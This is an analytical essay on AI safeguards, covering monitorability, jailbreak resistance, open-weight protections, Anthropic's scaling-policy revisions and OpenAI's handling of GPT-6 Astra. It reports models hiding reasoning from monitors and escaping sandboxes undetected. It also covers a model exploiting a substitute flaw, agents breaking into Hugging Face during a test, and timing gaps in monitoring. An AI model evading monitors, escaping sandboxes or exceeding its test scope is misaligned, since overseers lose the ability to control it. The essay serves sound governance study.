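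The closest thing to a test under real conditions is to watch models do real work. Developers do this with monitors, often other AI models, that check an agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from such evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitoring could catch the consequences of bad goals, but it does not show that a model's goals are good.

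Monitoring is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports AISI's results from testing models before release. According to the figures given by 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model in the tests managed problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can solve harder problems this way has less need to write down reasoning that a monitor could read.

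AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following instructions, so the results show what they can do but not how often they would do it unprompted.

In another experiment, AISI told models to try to get out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The Mythos 5.2 tested was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the figure excludes runs in which it refused to try, which made up 64 percent of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the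 most complicated actions.

AISI still expects monitoring to work when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends weakening it will reverse by themselves. Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

Published dates for solving this problem are hard to find, but AISI did forecast a decline in oversight. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to set out how this might happen. By December, AISI had found that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than it had expected. A company that waits for its models to become capable before gathering evidence about their goals may therefore find that evidence harder to get.

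Without an agreed measure, a company will probably use a safety case to announce that it has this safeguard, and outsiders will have to judge whether its tests, monitoring and interpretability results together support that claim. I expect reasonable experts to disagree about the first safety case, even if the model is safe.

### Resisting misuse by well-resourced attackers

A company could reach SL5 and still give dangerous help to a paying customer, because RAND's security levels cover theft of a model's weights, not misuse through its ordinary interface. A safeguard against such misuse would have to reliably stop even a skilled team with plenty of time and money from getting help with something like a biological weapon.

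Developers combine several imperfect defences, so that an attacker who gets past one may still fail at the next. This approach is known as defence-in-depth. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs (as Anthropic did with the classifiers it introduced for ASL-3), and monitor use after release.

AISI has measured progress against universal jailbreaks, which are general ways around a model's safety rules. Its testers needed minutes to find one for an earlier generation of models and several hours for a later one, a roughly 40-fold improvement, according to the British government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. However, every system AISI tested remained vulnerable, and protection varied between companies.

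Requiring several hours of expert work may be enough to stop a novice, but it would hardly hinder the kind of operation SL5 is meant to resist. Another 40-fold improvement would raise the effort to perhaps a few hundred hours, or several weeks for one specialist, which a state or a rich criminal group could still easily supply. The next improvement may also not be as large.

Attackers also have some lasting advantages. They need to succeed only once, and they can study a defence after its designers have finished with it. Bengio and colleagues describe a public exercise that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on AI models. They also cite some evidence that getting around safeguards is taking fewer resources relative to building and maintaining them. This is compatible with AISI's more encouraging result, because the best-defended systems can get much stronger even as attacks on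 AI systems in general take fewer resources.

A company could block more attacks by refusing more requests, but it would lose useful business. The same programming skills that help a customer fix software can help a criminal break into it. The strictest filters are therefore easiest to justify for narrow subjects with few legitimate users, and hardest to justify for requests that could help with cyberattacks.

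The way to test this safeguard is fairly clear. A company could hire expert attackers, give them a fixed amount of time and money, and publish how far they got. Manufacturers of safes similarly rate a safe by how many minutes it withstands an expert with tools. People would still disagree about how many hours are enough, but they would have a common measure. Better attackers might succeed where the hired experts failed, so the rating would need regular renewal.

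### Safeguards that survive publication

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and adapt. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer loses control once the weights are published. Only protections inside the model remain, and users can try to train those away. A lasting safeguard would have to make restoring a dangerous ability about as hard as building it from scratch.

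Unlearning has not permanently removed knowledge from models, since a little further training can bring it back. Researchers have also tried to suppress particular concepts, such as violence, inside a model, but Bengio and colleagues report that people with the skill to retrain models can often undo this too.

The most promising method is to filter dangerous material out of the data before training, so that the model never learns it and has nothing to recover. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this protects open-weight models more robustly. It appears to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

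Filtering still has limits. Training datasets are so large that developers struggle to be sure they have removed everything they meant to. They also cannot filter out skills that customers want, such as programming. Someone who has the removed material could presumably train the model on it, although that would take more expertise than removing a refusal. Bengio and colleagues concluded in November 2025 that protections for open-weight models were still "immature", and gave no date for when they might mature.

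In principle, a developer can easily test the protection before publication by giving experts the weights and a budget, then measuring how much of the budget they need to restore the dangerous ability. But if an attack succeeds after release, the developer of an open model cannot recall the copies, whereas the developer of a closed model can add a new filter. An open model's protection would therefore have to hold against retraining methods that people invent years later, and no test before release can show that it will.

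Bengio and colleagues found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and that the gap had been shrinking. A dangerous ability that a company guards carefully today may appear in a freely downloadable model next year, whatever the company's framework requires. Safeguards that survived retraining would also make weight security less critical, because a stolen model would be much less dangerous.

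### Will AI speed up the research?

AI systems already help with AI research and may also help develop the missing safeguards, most plausibly where a computer can check the result. Anthropic built a system to probe its biological-weapons filters, and a company can use one like it to find weaknesses before attackers do. Nevo wants the US government to invest in automated rewriting of insecure software and in formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Better AI should make both cheaper.

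AI speeds up work on dangerous capabilities as well as work on safeguards. Suppose a safeguard needs six more years of research and the dangerous capability is four years away. If AI doubles the speed of both, the safeguard takes three years and the capability two. The delay shrinks from two years to one, but AI advances twice as fast during that year, so the danger may grow just as much before the safeguard arrives.

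Work that AI cannot speed up is more likely to be late. In this example, if the capability arrives in two years instead of four, a secure data centre that takes three years to build will be ready a year late instead of a year early. This is a particular problem for SL5, which depends on construction and on chip designs that manufacturers finalise years in advance. The Task Force's answer is to start the slow work now, before companies know exactly when they will need it.

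AI may help less than its supporters hope in gathering evidence about a model's goals. It can run more experiments and propose better tests, but people still have to decide whether the results justify trusting the model. They also have to consider whether the model doing the research is trustworthy, because an untrustworthy one could make mistakes in its own favour that its supervisors would find hard to spot. Progress in capabilities research is easier to check, because a company can usually see whether a new model does better on a task.

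Equal acceleration is not inevitable. A company could give safety research a larger share of its computing power and its AI researchers, and a breakthrough in interpretability could change the situation quickly. Nevo nevertheless expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who need evaluations and approvals first. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned in October that rapid progress in capabilities had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, and that risks were now emerging earlier, during model development.

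## What became of Anthropic's promise to pause until its safeguards were ready?

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop building stronger models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It never had to stop under that promise. Its first new set of safeguards, called ASL-3, was ready in May 2025, and the company dropped the promise in February 2026, before defining the next set. Less than nine months later, it announced that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Under the old policy, it would probably have had to pause then.

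Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Version | Date | Main change affecting missing safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises a pause if safeguards lag, and a definition of ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the pause, adds a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops the promise to define the next level in advance |
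| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the pause, adds the Roadmap, Risk Reports and commitments that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Rewords the AI research threshold, confirms that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for outside review of Risk Reports |
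| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Rewords the AI research threshold again |

### The 2023 promise

Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone. Unlike the highest biosafety level, which covers existing pathogens, ASL-4 would cover systems nobody had built. Anthropic compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it".

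Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the required safety procedures. During training, staff would regularly run tests designed to give a warning slightly before a model became dangerous. If a test gave a warning and the security measures for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and study the model. If the study confirmed that the model was close to the next level, training would resume only after Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and its executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

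This procedure had a gap because ASL-4 was not yet defined. Anthropic promised to define it and write the tests for it before training any ASL-3 model. In the meantime, it gave a rough sketch of the requirements. Stealing an ASL-4 model should be prohibitively costly, even for a state helped by a significant number of employees and the model itself. Anthropic would need an affirmative case that the model would not try to undermine the company's safety measures, and outside auditors would check the work. Anthropic expected the security alone to need new research and "multiple years of advance planning".

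The policy's escape clause was narrow. Anthropic could imagine loosening the rules substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, but it would do so only in consultation with governments. It rejected the more ordinary excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous. However, Anthropic could also amend the whole policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

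### How the promise loosened

In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but gave itself more flexibility in applying it. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own now prompted more tests instead of automatically triggering ASL-3. The company also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six and described safeguards more by the results they should achieve.

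Anthropic (2026) reports that in its first year under the policy, it completed one set of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance.

The escape clause also widened. In the second series of versions, Anthropic allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. A careless competitor could now trigger the clause without a rogue state or an emergency. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always contained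 wording about revising key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, which is a generous description of the 2023 clause.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before building models at the level below. It said that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, so it was better to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic still partly did what it had promised, because the same version of its policy named two capabilities that would require more than ASL-3: substantially helping the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, and dramatically accelerating AI progress. But the safeguards remained largely undefined.

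The reasoning was respectable, but the timing was awkward because Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3, Claude Opus 4, less than two months later. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to the dropped promise when the model came out. Anthropic's version history did not explicitly mention the change, but it linked to a marked-up copy of the policy that did.

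### ASL-3, the safeguard that arrived

ASL-3 combined a deployment standard, meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, with a security standard, meant to stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights.

Anthropic's October 2024 plan for deployment had four layers of defence. The first was control over who could use a model with weaker restrictions. The second was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read a user's request and the main model's answer and estimate whether either is harmful. The classifier that reads the answer updates its estimate as the answer appears, so it can cut the answer off partway. The third was slower monitoring for anything the classifiers missed, perhaps with a model that is cheap to run scanning all the text and passing suspicious cases to a better one. The fourth was a procedure for quickly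 finding and patching new jailbreaks.

Anthropic called the filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trained them on examples that an AI model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In tests it published in early 2025, attempted jailbreaks succeeded 86 percent of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4 percent of the time against a guarded one. The guarded model refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests and needed 23.7 percent more computing power. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Four people got through all eight of its questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

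The classifiers also took a good deal of staff time. Karnofsky describes engineers building them into the systems that serve customers, staff handling complaints about blocked harmless requests, and others deciding which customers deserved exemptions. Companies that sold Claude on their own platforms had to run the classifiers too. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models this resistant to jailbreaks without something like its policy, because so many departments with other priorities had to cooperate. He is less sure the result was worth the effort.

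The promise seems to have helped produce a technique. Researchers gave the classifiers priority largely because the policy required robustness to jailbreaks, and Anthropic had working safeguards when it needed them. How much the promise improved safety is less clear. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an outside tester reported finding a general way past the biological-weapons filters in about 40 person-hours. Anthropic patched it after the tester reported it. That much work might deter a casual user, but it would barely slow a group serious about building a weapon.

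Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. By February 2026, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, so it had met the ASL-3 standard without establishing that its models had crossed the capability threshold.

The security half of ASL-3 is a weaker success. About a week before activation, Anthropic reduced the range of attackers the standard had to stop. The standard had originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that insiders hardly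 affected the risk because few employees could steal the weights.

That argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but Anthropic could have made it at any time in the previous year. Karnofsky's account suggests that the question came up so late because staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some believed that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. He thinks Anthropic probably met the less demanding interpretation even without its most ambitious measure, a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. So the company met its security standard partly by improving security and partly by settling on that interpretation.

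### Version 3.0

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the next threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Had the model reached it, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. But the company said that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

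Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy, giving three reasons (Anthropic, 2026). Test results were ambiguous, so reaching a threshold did not persuade anyone outside the company that the danger was real. Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. And the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve, as with SL5. Anthropic had considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made them easy to meet, but decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Dropping the requirement left the company just as free to proceed as easy definitions would have, but it was more honest.

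Version 3.0 moved SL4-type security into its advice for the whole industry and introduced the Roadmap. It also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. In these reports, the company must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are equally dangerous. It must explain why it believes the benefits justify going ahead.

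Only two commitments to delay remain from the pause, and both depend on competitors. One applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead, and the other when all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk. The first delay lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, so a competitor could end it by catching up, even if nobody had found the missing safeguard. Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better and Anthropic could copy it at similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime. Karnofsky regards these commitments mostly as a signal of the company's intentions, and expects them to do little good or harm as written.

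### The argument over dropping the pause

Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, three months before ASL-3 took effect. His main argument is that a commitment leads to useful work only when people think they can meet it. ASL-3 was hard but proved achievable, and the company worked on it with urgency. The goals for ASL-4 were "daunting and abstract". Staff could either try something unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He compares this to running a 5K, where he gets a faster time by aiming for a personal record than for the world record.

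Another possible explanation for the lack of urgency is that nobody had told Anthropic's staff exactly what ASL-4 required. Anthropic never wrote a detailed standard for ASL-4, as it had for ASL-3. It had planned to write one before training ASL-3 models, but abandoned that plan in March 2025. The ASL-4 experience doesn't show whether staff lacked urgency for this reason or because the target was out of reach, although Karnofsky's argument about protecting weights from states would hold even with a perfectly written standard.

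His second, more troubling argument is that Anthropic's own policy would require a pause that could badly damage the company if it decided that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He does not think anyone at Anthropic made an unreasonable call, but he wanted risk assessments from people who could report bad news without shutting down the business.

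This is unusually good evidence because he was describing a weakness in his own employer's judgment. It also suggests that people took the promise seriously, since nobody would feel pressure to avoid a finding unless they thought the consequences might follow.

Karnofsky also thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would have achieved little. Some competitors would have treated it as an opportunity. The public would have seen a company raising an alarm it could not back up, since there may be a long period in which developers can neither show that a model is safe nor convince others that it is dangerous. He does not rule out a unilateral pause in some circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify those circumstances well enough in advance to commit to pausing.

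Karnofsky argues that if Anthropic had kept the promise, planning to invoke the escape clause if the time came, the Roadmap would have competed with a second, incompatible list of priorities. He also expected that invoking the clause at the last minute would cause no useful alarm and would teach other companies that they could scrap their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient.

Researchers at GovAI noted that Anthropic had dropped the pause and moved SL4-type security into its advice for the industry, and they described their initial reaction as "rather negative". The blogger Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now had almost no meaningful commitments about which models it would release. It had promised to make a good argument for safety, he wrote, but "They decide what is a good argument." He accepted that the company might not know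 all of its red lines, but thought it a bad sign that it could not name any.

Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the text ensures that a Risk Report or a Roadmap will be good. He expects pressure to come from readers, who can compare what different companies publish. He also thinks that developers don't yet understand the higher risks well enough to write a useful list of controls, and would prefer something like drug regulation, in which a company argues its case and somebody else decides. That would answer Mowshowitz's objection, but it requires a regulator. Until there is one, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the decision.

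The angriest objections came from people who had believed the promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post, who helps run the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He had warned them that no company could protect its model weights from states without drastic measures, and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. They told him he did not understand computer security. He and Karnofsky now largely agree about what is achievable, but disagree about whether Anthropic had made a promise.

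Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier comments the critic quoted, replied that he had been rebutting a narrower claim, that the policy didn't specify when Anthropic would pause. He added that he had always expected such policies to work by turning into regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely. The critic compared the situation to a website that tells a worried user it has committed never to share private messages, then uses a clause allowing it to change its privacy policy, and shares them. The website would have followed its own rules, but the user would still have good reason to feel deceived.

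Karnofsky defends himself better than he defends Anthropic. His earlier writing discussed escape clauses and presented the benefits mainly as a way to get better public policy. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He also disputes that it could revise the policy whenever it liked, since this revision took him a year of effort. But the resistance came from inside Anthropic, and outsiders could not add to it.

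People also made plans around the promise. The LessWrong commenter knew people who thought it vital for the United States to beat China to powerful AI, and who assumed that Anthropic would protect its models from Chinese theft because it had committed to. He also argues that many talented people went into building capability tests because they expected the results to trigger action. People who relied on a promise can't recover the years they spent, even though the company regains its flexibility as soon as it withdraws. In his view, "If-then commitments are dead." Another participant, who had been more optimistic, replied that the commenter's view of these policies had held up better than his own, though he disagreed with significant parts of the argument.

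### The Roadmap's first eight months

Karnofsky predicted that achievable public goals would drive more progress than unreachable requirements. The record so far is mixed, and readers can check it using Anthropic's log of every change.

Anthropic's best result was the automated system for attacking its own biological-weapons filters. According to the company, the system needed 24 to 48 hours for work that had taken human participants in its bug bounty weeks or months. Anthropic also built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights, which would help reveal whether an attacker had tampered with a model. It published the policy proposals it had promised for July.

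Some goals led to less than their wording suggested. Anthropic finished a report on how long to keep customer data, which it needs to detect misuse, but then decided not to set a further goal because, it said, a separate internal project made one unnecessary. In May, when it postponed its inventory of extreme security measures, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. If that works, the company will have changed its mind about feasibility within months because it started building, which supports setting goals that look slightly too hard.

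The alignment goal went worst. Anthropic's *Previous goals* preserves the original wording, with a target date of 1 October 2026. By then, Anthropic was to check its training data systematically against the constitution that describes how Claude should behave, use interpretability in its assessments, and thoroughly test its own arguments for the model's safety. It did use interpretability, but it stopped routine checks of the training data because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and it tested its safety arguments less extensively than intended. On 19 October it retired the goal while it considered which goals would be most effective.

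The current Roadmap sets goals with target dates for security, misuse and policy, but none specifically for alignment. Anthropic still does alignment research and assesses its models, but it now has no public deadline for obtaining evidence about a model's goals, which is the safeguard researchers are furthest from having.

### Anthropic meets its research threshold

The AI research threshold soon tested the new arrangement. Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. Acceleration counts as dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also be a plausible cause, and the trend must seem likely to produce further acceleration.

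Doubling the rate of progress means getting two years' worth in one. Suppose that computing power and the efficiency of the methods each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement. A year at double the rate would then bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this, because their work also depends on other things, such as computing power.

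Anthropic reworded this threshold in April and again in July. The July change excluded cases where AI merely makes up for a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". It also had trouble showing which side of the threshold it was on. METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

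The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, said that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

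Karnofsky had hoped that Anthropic would find it easier to be candid once an unwelcome finding no longer forced a pause. The August report is only one case, and its private version was fairly candid, but the public version was more reassuring than the company's own analysis supported. Removing the pause requirement may have reduced the pressure on Anthropic's internal assessments without removing other reasons to sound reassuring in public.

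METR then studied the acceleration directly. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

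METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Lorica adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

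Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster, which is a sensible concern, particularly for anyone worried about the pace of AI. But Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause with a promise of openness, and the most important evidence about automated research may often be too useful to competitors to publish.

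The terms for outside reviewers are still developing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic requested no redactions. For the November assessment, METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

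In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company appeared to have met it already. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Four days later, Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

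The capability arrived earlier than Anthropic had planned for. Its Roadmap describes full automation or dramatic acceleration of research as plausible "as soon as early 2027", by which time Anthropic expected to have achieved most of the Roadmap's goals. Although these goals were easier than ASL-4, two of them were not yet due when the capability arrived: central records of all Anthropic's critical AI development and automated investigation of cyberattacks, both due on 1 January 2027.

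Anthropic's plan for models that cross the threshold consists largely of the Roadmap's goals, along with alignment assessments and Risk Reports. If the public version of a Risk Report on such a model leaves out information a reasonable safety researcher would need, at least one outside reviewer must see every section. The company may withhold only what the law requires it to withhold or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights, and it will ask the reviewers to publish their findings. The commitments that depend on competitors can also take effect once a model crosses the threshold.

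Even these duties may not apply yet. The policy requires outside review and the competitor commitments only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. But the company based its announcement on models it had not yet built, so it could argue that no existing model qualifies and that most of the new duties will begin only when one does.

Under the policy that Anthropic replaced in February, the same finding would have forced the company to stop, weaken its security requirement, or use its escape clause. Karnofsky wrote that people generally understood the old requirements for this level to include protecting the weights from state-backed attackers, which he considered not achievable in the time available.

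Karnofsky had always insisted that dropping the commitment left Anthropic free to stop if it thought this wise, and the company did pause general releases later in November. But outsiders can rely less on a voluntary pause, because Anthropic can end it whenever it decides to. The 2023 promise would have required both training and release to wait until the safeguards were in place.

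## What did OpenAI do when a model may have reached a level with no written safeguards?

In August 2026, six months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, OpenAI found that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for halting development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra but continued some development. It also tightened its security and monitoring, and it released the model 27 days after announcing the finding. By early December, it had apparently not published a standard for Critical safeguards.

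### What OpenAI had promised

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated each model's risk from low to critical, both with and without safeguards. It could keep developing a model only if safeguards brought the risk down to "high" or below, though work that made the model safer could continue regardless. In an example scenario close to what happened in 2026, staff forecast that a model will reach critical cyber risk within six months, and OpenAI stops training it until safeguards bring the risk back to "high". An outside auditor, if a qualified one exists, confirms this before development continues.

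In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the levels to two, High and Critical. The rule relevant to Astra, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), required the company to "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Nearly identical wording covers biological and chemical weapons and AI that improves itself. OpenAI also required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model was still in development, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

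OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 has the same definition of the top cyber level, but no instruction to halt.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026 (legal duties) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top cyber level | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects", or plans and carries out new kinds of attack alone | Finds and exploits them in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or the same alternative | Same as April 2025 |
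| Further development | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to "high" | Halt until OpenAI specifies Critical safeguards | Allowed if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Release | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to "medium" | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Allowed if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of tests and safeguards | At OpenAI's discretion | At OpenAI's discretion |

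The 2025 version made the Critical level easier to reach. The 2023 wording required a model to find exploitable flaws in all software, which hardly any model could do, so OpenAI might have rated Astra only "high" under that version. In 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the critical thresholds seemed too high. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* still described the cybersecurity threshold as "extremely high" in 2025, about sixteen months before Astra reached it.

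The 2025 instruction required OpenAI to specify the safeguards before ending a halt, but not to publish them or get anyone else's approval.

### The finding and the pauses

Shortly before the finding, agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model in a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then suspended some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some for Astra. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers reward good results.) According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI used the time to strengthen its training systems after the break-in. It might well have paused this training even without a rule about Critical models.

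The finding about Astra came on 7 August. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI said it would test Astra in isolated environments, restrict its access to networks and tools, encrypt its weights and monitor everything the model did as an agent. It paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

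OpenAI planned to slow Astra's development rather than halt it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the slowdown would last until OpenAI had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) added that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical.

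OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained at a smaller scale, checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. Some training and testing of Astra already met the new security requirements. A significant number of other workloads remained paused, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the secure systems first. It said the costs and delays to its research were great.

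The company also announced it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite already in progress. Less than three months earlier, OpenAI had called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, after putting the new safety and security requirements in place. It still held back some smaller experimental runs. Four days later, it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

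The evidence of Astra's hacking ability was strong. In tests led by OpenAI's experts, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system. Its perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws was weaker evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. While taking that test, Astra discovered two other flaws that nobody had reported.

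### What monitoring costs

OpenAI had already monitored its internal coding agents and its most important reinforcement learning runs, but not every run in which a model could use tools. The new system covers all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. It covers all tool use by Astra.

The system first uses detectors that need little compute to check the model's internal activity at every token, a piece of text about the size of a word. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they establish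 within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If both steps took the full time, a model that can find and exploit flaws by itself could continue for about an hour after the activity came to light.

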